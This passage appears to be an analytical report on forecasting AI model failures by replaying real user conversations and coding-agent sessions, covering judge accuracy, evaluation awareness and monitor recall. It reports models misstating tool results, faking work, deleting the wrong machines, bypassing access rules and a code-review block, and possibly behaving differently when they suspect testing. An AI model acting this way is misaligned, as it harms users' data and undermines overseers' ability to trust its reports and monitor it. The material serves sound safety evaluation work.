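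The risk applies to both main cases. OpenAI trained its model with the same guides that defined non-compliance in live traffic. Anthropic used Claude both to grade the training responses and to measure sycophancy. Neither company has shown that its judges became less accurate after training, but a new model could have learned to satisfy the definition used in both training and measurement without fully meeting that definition's purpose.

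Developers can keep part of their evidence out of training. Keeping all of it out would avoid the problem but make the catalogue pointless. One judge might supply the reward while another, from a different developer and with separately written instructions, measures the result. Some types of scenario should appear only in tests. After training, the team should repeat its random audit of the answers that the judge passed.

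## Testing the next model on replayed conversations

Before releasing a candidate model, a developer can test it on a realistic mix of situations by having it answer messages that people have already sent to its predecessor. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It used early versions of the method for the system cards of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and in June 2026 Williams and colleagues published the method with a test of how well it predicts failures after release.

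The procedure has six steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from the predecessor's recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is a prefix.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the catalogue doesn't yet contain.
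4. **Freeze the judges.** The team adds any new kinds to the catalogue, then fixes the instructions for each judge model.
5. **Forecast.** The judges label the new answers. The share that contains each failure is the forecast of how often it will happen after release.
6. **Measure again.** Once the model is public, the same judges label a sample of its real conversations. The team then checks whether it missed any kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close each forecast came.

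The last step turns a test score into a prediction that can be proved wrong. But because the same judges produce both the forecast and the measured outcome, a close match shows only that the simulation predicts what the judges will flag. If the judges miss half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured outcome exactly while both figures are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 from each of the first three models and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The judge labelled only the final answer in each conversation, for each of the 20 categories that OpenAI tracks. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which it measured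 in the second and third weeks after release.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The team judged each forecast by how many times too high or too low it was. For a forecast *f* and a real rate *r*,

error = max(*f* / *r*, *r* / *f*).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasts of half or double the real rate both score 2. Forecasting 2 failures per 100,000 when the real rate is 4 scores the same as forecasting 200 when it is 400. The team calculated the rate for *K* failures in *N* answers as (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1) to avoid dividing by zero when a failure never appears.

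Hate content appeared in 17.8 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a rate of 25.1 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 39.0, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.6 (39.0 / 25.1). It predicted a rise, but only about a third of the actual one. Assuming no change would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of 2.2 (39.0 / 17.8).

The forecast for calculator hacking was much less accurate. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the failure became about three times as common instead of falling by 85% as predicted.

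These and other results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
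| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method did best on Lying About Tools, in which the model misstates or invents tool results. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common.

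### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which failures will become more common. To predict this, Williams and colleagues had the old and new models answer the same prefixes and compared their simulated failure rates. For hate content, the rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. A fault in the simulation that lowers both rates equally won't affect the predicted direction of change.

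A team might use the same comparison to correct the forecast. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or 31.2, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0. However, the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92.1 to 81.4 when the real rate was 110.2.

The test mainly compared the simulation with OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real messages that earlier models had handled badly. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

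The gap is partly due to the prompts about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of them, so they always predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted the three resulting ties as misses. Without the ties, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the prompts score 7 out of 10. Counting the ties as misses is fair, because a test that never registers a failure is a poor warning system, but harder prompts about extremism might have closed much of the gap. Only four of the 13 changes, those for GPT-5.4, were forecast blind. The simulation got all four right and the prompts got two.

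For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted 8 directions correctly and the prompts predicted 9, so neither method is much use for telling a slight improvement from a slight decline.

To compare forecasts of the rates themselves, the team had to convert scores on challenging prompts into rates in real traffic. For each category, it fitted the line

log(real rate) = α × log(share of unsafe answers to the prompts) + β

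to the results of the three earlier models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories. But a line through three points is a fragile basis for a forecast. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. OpenAI did not design the prompts to measure rates, so beating them at this task is a modest achievement.

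### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

It was harder to beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared the two using a score that rewards a forecast for making the actual result probable. If the forecast is *p* and *K* of *N* answers contain the failure, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. When a failure is rare and its real rate is θ, a forecast *p* differs in score from the old rate *b* by approximately

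(*p* − *b*) − θ × log(*p* / *b*).

With rates per 100,000 answers, hate content gives (25.1 − 17.8) − 39.0 × log(25.1 / 17.8), or about −6, which favours the simulation. Calculator hacking gives about +57, which counts heavily against it. The simulation did better than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but the sum over all 20 was +65, so it did slightly worse on average.

The team then checked how easily chance could produce such a result. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The team tried every combination of signs, and in 66% of them the simulation did at least as well as it actually had. The test therefore provides no evidence that the simulation beats the previous model's rates overall.

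Two common failures affected this total most. Fabricated Facts added about 100 and Lying About Tools subtracted about 97. Without Fabricated Facts, the total would have favoured the simulation. This category is also hard to measure. OpenAI suspected in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives for it, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the category's judge as having lower precision. The result is therefore better read as a draw than as a defeat for the simulation.

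Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. In the other nine categories, it had the smaller error in only three. They suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the real rate hardly changes. This is plausible, but the split relies on hindsight, because nobody knows before a release which failure rates will change. In categories selected for changing by a factor of at least 1.5, a forecast of no change is also necessarily off by at least that factor.

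Even so, a developer who assumes the old rates will hold gets no warning when a failure is about to triple, as Lying About Tools did, while the simulation can provide one. A sensible team would start from the old rates and investigate wherever the simulation predicts a large change.

### What the team fixed in advance

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They filed their hypotheses, forecasts and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. They predicted that the simulation would beat both the previous model's rates and the challenging prompts, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above their detection threshold.

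After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They left the categories, hypotheses, scoring and measurement period unchanged. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

They found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the forecasts from challenging prompts, and correcting it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error in which they entered GPT-5.2's rate of Fabricated Facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Correcting that number alone turned the comparison with previous rates from slightly favourable to slightly unfavourable.

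The table shows how the results changed. Each *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Version of the analysis | Compared with previous rates | Compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release, 6 March | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
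| Improved simulation, 20 April | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The March forecasts were the only ones OpenAI could have used when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are good evidence about the improved simulation if the team kept to its rule about not looking. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections weakened their case, so it is unlikely that they were searching for a favorable analysis.

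### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 did sums in its browser tool and presented them as searches. This behavior presumably scored higher in training than it should have, perhaps because answers that used the browser looked better researched. Even if the sum is right, the user is misled about where the answer came from.

This failure shows why replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviour. GPT-5 didn't have the habit, so a search of its traffic would not have found it. But its users asked many questions that involved calculation, and the habit appeared when GPT-5.1 answered the same messages. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have detected it before GPT-5.1's release.

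The audit's designers ran it after OpenAI knew about the failure, so they knew what a success would look like, even if nobody told the judges what to look for. They also had no other new failure to test it on, so the audit's record is one success in one attempt. An audit that catches only one in 20 new failures would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also an easy case. OpenAI says it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The audit would have included far fewer examples of a new failure a hundredth as common.

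The poor forecast for GPT-5.4 also suggests that the audit could miss a fairly common failure. Suppose a new failure has a real rate of 35 per 100,000 answers but, like calculator hacking, appears in the simulation at a rate of only 1.7. A sample of 200,000 simulated answers would then contain about three examples instead of 70, and those three might be missed or dismissed as noise. A larger sample would only partly make up for this.

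### Unfaithful simulations and changing conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was public, then had it answer prefixes from both its own traffic and GPT-5.2's.

Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and *r*(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

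*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on different conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares the simulation with reality on conversations from the same period, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. The two can offset each other. If new conversations make a failure twice as common but the simulation also doubles the failure's rate, the forecast will match the real rate.

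The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly faithful, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 of the error in the calculator hacking forecast, and the simulation must have made that failure look at least eight times rarer than it was.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the worst errors should shrink in later forecasts. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as a web search whose results change from day to day, are harder to reproduce.

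A developer can't run the full breakdown before release, because the breakdown needs real conversations with the candidate. But the developer can check the simulation on the old model. For GPT-5.2, the old model here, the simulated rate of hate content was 14.3 per 100,000 and the real rate was 17.8, so the team could have known before releasing the candidate that its simulation underestimated hate content.

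The conversations themselves change as people find new uses for a more capable model and as the news and the school year affect what they ask. The prefixes also contain the old model's answers, and the new model might have led the conversation somewhere else. Sampling from the most recent weeks should reduce the effect of gradual changes. It will help less with the sudden changes that come with a release, and in this study the largest changes in failure rates happened between models.

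### One answer at a time

The simulation replaces a single answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the candidate would have done next. A model might respond well to the first sign of a delusion but start agreeing with it after an hour of argument. The old model's earlier answers can also influence the candidate, which might continue agreeing with the delusion if the old model had already done so, or find it easier to challenge if the old model had challenged it. Anthropic used this effect deliberately when it tested whether new Claude models could recover from their predecessors' sycophantic replies, but in a simulation meant to estimate failure rates, it can push the estimate up or down.

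The forecast for emotional reliance may be an example. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000, slightly fewer than with GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 32.1. This category covers answers that encourage unhealthy dependence on the model, and such dependence could easily build up over many messages. But an unfaithful simulation might also explain the error, and one category is too little evidence to decide.

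Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That makes sense for most of their categories, because a judge can recognise a false claim about a search, for example, from one answer. Simulating more turns also requires another model to play the user, and its messages may be less realistic than those the user actually wrote. OpenAI still thinks simulating several turns might improve the method.

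OpenAI covers part of the gap with a separate test for conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. A simulated user responds to whatever the candidate model says, and judges check every answer for violations instead of only the last. OpenAI makes the simulated users adversarial, so the test can show that a model gives in under pressure but not how often it will do so with real people.

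### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has published little evidence comparing its forecasts with outcomes. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it had the model answer recent conversation prefixes from GPT-5.4's traffic. OpenAI called the process experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases", which it could see by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates. It expected GPT-5.5 to behave better than GPT-5.4 in some ways and worse in others. The forecasts covered only the model, and OpenAI expected fewer violations in the live product because other safeguards would block some of them.

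The GPT-5.6 card, published that July, does not report how the GPT-5.5 forecasts turned out. OpenAI would normally have included this, but it had changed the simulation too much since making the forecasts for a fair comparison. It says it will prioritize making this comparison possible for future cards.

The harassment forecasts show how much the measurement had changed between the two cards. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, through the new simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment. But the cards forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent drop of 85%.

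That direct comparison is the most useful part of the GPT-5.6 forecasts. It predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with these exceptions and changes in other behaviour:

| Behaviour | Predicted change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Up 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers |
| Disallowed mental health responses | Down about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% |
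| Concealing uncertainty | Down 10% |
| Misrepresenting completed work | Down about 30% |

The simulation produced no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

Some of the changes in the table may be due to chance. OpenAI treated a difference as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising from noise, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, this standard could produce about two false alarms. A stricter standard would have made OpenAI more likely to miss a real increase, which is the more serious mistake in a safety test.

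OpenAI also checked the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer prefixes from its own traffic. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. These figures are not directly comparable with the June study's median of 1.5, because they leave out the effect of changing conversations. The remaining errors for disallowed content were mostly small enough to be noise, but several for other misbehaviour were too large to be noise, so differences between the simulation and the live product still affected the results.

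OpenAI did check one forecast against actual use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. The simulation in the safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again covers internal coding work. Those sections don't forecast failure rates in ChatGPT conversations, where OpenAI had done the most to validate the method.

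### Whether the model can tell it is in a simulation

A forecast is useful only if the candidate model behaves in the simulation as it would with real users. Williams and colleagues therefore used three measures of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. They had GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and decide whether each came from a test. They searched the candidate's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They also searched for metagaming, a broader category that Schoen and Nitishinskaya define on OpenAI's alignment blog as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself. For example, a model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test.

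The conventional alignment tests in the comparison looked for scheming, such as secretly sabotaging a task, and for reward hacking:

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Scheming tests | Reward hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

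GPT-5.2 recognised tests of ability almost as reliably. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The low figures for simulated traffic are the strongest result in the study. On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, while the alignment tests were often hundreds of times higher on the measures based on reasoning. In the comments on the forum version of the work by Williams and colleagues, one person suggested that the simulated figures were slightly lower than the real ones because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, which may happen less in a simulation without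 realistic tools.

However, the comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new candidate has to continue answers written by another model, and may detect that the style or the facts aren't its own. The transcript reader also had to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model assessing whether a live user would read its answer might look for other clues, such as signs that the conversation was several months old.

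Two of the three measures also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In one test described by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's o3 had the chance to falsify a log. The rate of metagaming fell from 54.9% in an early version to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

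Later results suggest that replayed conversations may not stay convincing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, with another model imitating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because that traffic came from several models, OpenAI considers this last comparison less informative than testing whether a judge can tell real work from simulated work.

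The high figure has at least two possible explanations. Astra may suspect it is being tested more often than earlier models do wherever it works, in which case its real traffic would show a similar rate. Or it may be better at noticing flaws in the simulation, which would make the forecast less reliable. OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated traffic, which favours the first explanation. But metagaming and evaluation awareness are different measures. Comparing Astra's evaluation awareness in the simulation with its evaluation awareness in real work after release would settle the question directly.

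OpenAI also repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had expressed awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% in the full set. Expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain most of Astra's advantage, although this check can't rule out unstated suspicion.

Models already show far more suspicion of being tested in conventional tests than in replayed conversations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not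 substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Developers have to measure the difference in suspicion between replayed conversations and conventional tests again for each new model.

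## Replaying the work of agents that use tools

A chat log contains almost everything a candidate model needs to write the next answer. An agent's log leaves out much more, because the agent works on files, programs and services outside the conversation. Suppose the old agent began a task by opening a settings file. The log contains the contents of that file, but if the candidate tries to run the software's tests first, the log doesn't contain the results it needs to choose its next steps. Williams and colleagues note that one run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on outside conditions or change them.

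Errors also accumulate over a long run. If each tool result in a replay has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, a run with 100 results has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no such error.

The developer could connect the candidate to the real tools, but the candidate might then delete a real database or leak a real password, which is the kind of harm the test was supposed to predict. Restoring every outside service to its state at the time of the original session would be safer, but it is often impractical.

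### Simulating the tools

OpenAI instead has a second language model write the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on the roughly 120,000 Codex sessions they had collected from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redid the final turn of sessions that GPT-5.4 had carried out, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A single turn can include a long series of actions.

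The simulator had four sources of help:

- **The original run.** If the candidate makes the same tool call as the old agent, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the result. It can also reproduce lost connections and other faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This helps less once the candidate takes a different route.
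- **The codebase as it stood.** The simulator has a copy of the code from the time of the session, in an isolated environment. If a command needs no network or other outside service, the simulator can run it there and return the actual output.
- **A database of past tool calls.** Examples from other conversations show what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
- **Read-only connections.** The simulator can consult network services to work out what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything. The services may have changed since the session, however, so their answers may not match the old code.

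Each source made the simulation more realistic by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

### Telling real runs from simulated ones

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a GPT-5.4 judge the conversation so far and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four sources of help and 49.5% of the time with all of them, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

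One simple way to interpret these figures is to assume that a share *d* of simulated runs contains a flaw that the judge always recognises, and that the judge guesses on the rest. The simulated version then wins (1 − *d*) / 2 of comparisons. A win rate of 11.6% implies obvious flaws in about 77% of runs, and 49.5% implies flaws in about 1%. When OpenAI repeated the test for later models, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which implies flaws in about 15% of runs. The judge in those tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the lower win rates may be due to worse simulations or a better judge.

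A result near 50% shows that this judge, with these instructions, could not tell the runs apart. Williams and colleagues had used agents to improve the simulator's instructions and the judge's alternately over eight rounds. The simulator may therefore avoid the flaws that GPT-5.4 detects but still have others that a different judge would detect.

The test is also a weak check on how well the simulator reproduces rare events. Serious misbehaviour occurs in around one run in a thousand or fewer. A simulator that never produced the unusual error message that triggers it could still fool the judge half the time, but the forecast rate of misbehaviour would be far too low.

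The candidate may also notice what an outside judge misses, because it can try a command and check whether the response makes sense. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in its own simulated cybersecurity exercises, in which language models wrote all the tool responses. According to OpenAI's card for Astra, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies.

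Replaying the old model on its own sessions is a more direct check, as it is for chats. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, it reported that the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the judge's confusion, although the error bars are wide for the rarest failures.

### What the simulation predicted for GPT-5.5

In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The GPT-5.5 card describes the overall difference as slight and nearly all of it as low in severity. OpenAI monitors agents' runs with a judge model that rates severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of runs, and neither reached level 4.

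OpenAI then sorted the flagged runs into narrower groups by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. Behaviours that became significantly more common included treating existing work as the model's own, ignoring the user's limits on code changes, and acting when the user had only asked a question. These descriptions are more useful for a catalogue than the category totals because a developer can write training scenarios from them.

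OpenAI's later cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra don't compare this forecast with how GPT-5.5 actually behaved in internal use. The nearest thing to a test is the match OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave no figures. Neither forecast was made entirely before the model was in use, because some of the prefixes came from staff already using a pre-final version of the candidate.

The forecasts also depend on how well the monitor recognises misbehaviour. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated level 3, it gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of attempts. With only 21 transcripts, even a perfect score would be consistent with missing up to about 13% of such cases. People at OpenAI mainly review transcripts that the monitor has rated 3 or 4, so some of the 21 may have been selected because the monitor flagged them, which would make its recall look better than it is.

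OpenAI estimated how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure by removing each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Most of the serious failures of a new kind would therefore have been among the transcripts that people seldom read. OpenAI was developing extra stages to pick out unusual cases at levels 1 and 2.

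OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for Astra and published the counts. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, the 53% reduction mentioned earlier. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives only the overall improvement, but the full card adds that Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

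Sol's 73 flags amount to 0.135% of tasks, more than ten times the 0.01% in the GPT-5.5 card. This doesn't mean that serious misbehaviour became ten times as common, because OpenAI had changed its severity levels and increased the number of categories from 6 to 11. OpenAI also used only tasks whose workspace it could reconstruct, which may have excluded those that depended most on outside systems.

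### What programmers report

OpenAI's staff are unusual users, so complaints from other programmers are a useful comparison. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the pages of 13 coding models and tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 possible safety failures, and people then read those and confirmed 547, all from ordinary work rather than deliberate attacks. To see whether researchers had studied the same problems, Al Hasan and Biswas also screened 68,816 papers and kept 185 that described failures in AI-written code.

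They defined 33 types of failure. The table shows several of the most common, along with one that researchers had studied more than users had reported:

| Failure | What the agent does | GitHub issues | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction or limit | 221 (40.4%) | 2 |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deletes data, code or system files without permission | 134 (24.5%) | 0 |
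| Authorisation bypass | Gets around access controls | 100 (18.3%) | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | Loses track of the state of the work or of earlier limits | 89 (16.3%) | 1 |
| Deception | Claims to have done something, with no evidence that it did | 86 (15.7%) | 0 |
| Fabrication | Forges evidence, such as a test log, to support a claim | 53 (9.7%) | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | Exposes passwords or other sensitive data | 44 (8.0%) | 13 |
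| Package hallucination | Tries to use software packages that don't exist | 1 (0.2%) | 6 |

One issue can count under several types. "Deception" describes what the agent wrote and makes no claim about its intentions.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity. They linked 170 to lost data and 101 to security breaches. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and it chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30.

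We can't use these counts to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 547 reports. Like chats sent in with a feedback button, the reports also overrepresent serious failures, and the researchers removed bugs that had no operational impact. OpenAI's simulation of Astra, which didn't depend on complaints, produced about 200 times as many tasks with flags at levels 1 and 2 as with flags at level 3 or above. The two severity scales differ, but we would expect reporting bias to produce a contrast this large between the reports and the simulation.

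Nobody read the 15,797 issues that the language models rejected during selection, so the number of missed failures is unknown. More than 65% of the confirmed failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but that may be because people give agents these jobs most often.

The failure types are more reliable than their frequencies, because similar failures appear in OpenAI's simulation. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, Astra edited a deployment script to get around a rule that blocked unreviewed code. Al Hasan and Biswas would probably class both as authorisation bypasses.

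### Finding the first wrong step

An agent may take dozens more steps after a mistake before someone notices the damage. To fix the failure, a developer needs to find the first step where a competent agent with the same information would have acted differently and prevented the harm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes a suitable case from internal use. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The table contains an assessment of each step. Its last column gives invented counts of how often the agent would damage the wrong machines if a team replayed the run 100 times from just after that step, with simulated tools.

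| Step | Assessment | Wrong machines damaged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user authorises the deletion of machines 1, 2 and 3. | Clear instruction | 6 |
| Sol looks for them in one namespace (a section of the system with its own set of names) and doesn't find them. | Narrow search, but no harm yet | 30 |
| Sol chooses machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. | First wrong step | 95 |
| It stops active processes and forcibly removes working copies of code. | Damage | 100 |
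| It admits that unsaved work on machine 6 may be lost, and stops after the user objects. | Too late to prevent the damage | 100 |

The rise from 6 to 30 shows that the failed search was the trigger. The larger rise from 30 to 95 comes from Sol's decision to substitute other machines. Sol could still have searched elsewhere or asked the user, so a catalogue entry should describe the substitution as the model's behaviour and the missing names as the trigger.

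The team can then test other explanations by changing one thing at a time. It could first check whether machines 1, 2 and 3 were missing from that namespace. If the search tool had wrongly reported them missing, it would need repair, but Sol would still be at fault, because a message that one machine doesn't exist isn't permission to delete another. A tool would be at fault if Sol had asked it to delete machine 1 and it had deleted machine 5.

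To test the effect of the instruction's wording, the team could add "delete nothing else" and replay the run from after the failed search. If the count fell from 30 to 2, clearer wording would help users, but the original request had already named the machines. If the user had only asked the agent to "clean up the old machines", the unclear wording would be more responsible for the failure. GitHub reports often omit the user's exact prompt, which makes it hard to tell these cases apart.

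Some runs contain several independent mistakes. In one of the GitHub reports, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The model changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a software library without checking that the platform supported it, which crashed the live service. When the user complained about the configuration file, the model falsely claimed to have restored it. Obeying the instruction would have prevented the startup failure but not the crash, so a team has to trace each harm to its cause separately.

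### When agents influence one another

A replay of one agent keeps the other agents' messages as they appear in the log. The other agents can't respond if the candidate behaves differently, so the replay can't show whether they would copy a mistake or correct it. A new release may also replace many of the agents in a group at once, so the logged messages may be a poor guide to what the candidate will read in deployment.

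Cheating could spread this way. An agent that would not cheat alone might start after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and it might then keep cheating on new tasks.

Testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate how much they cheat when they can see one another's work. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that each of ten agents has a 2% chance of cheating on its own. If they work separately, the expected number of cheats is 0.2. If they can see one another's work, and one cheat gives every other agent a 50% chance of copying it, the expected number is about 1. An estimate based on replaying each agent alone would be only about a fifth of that.

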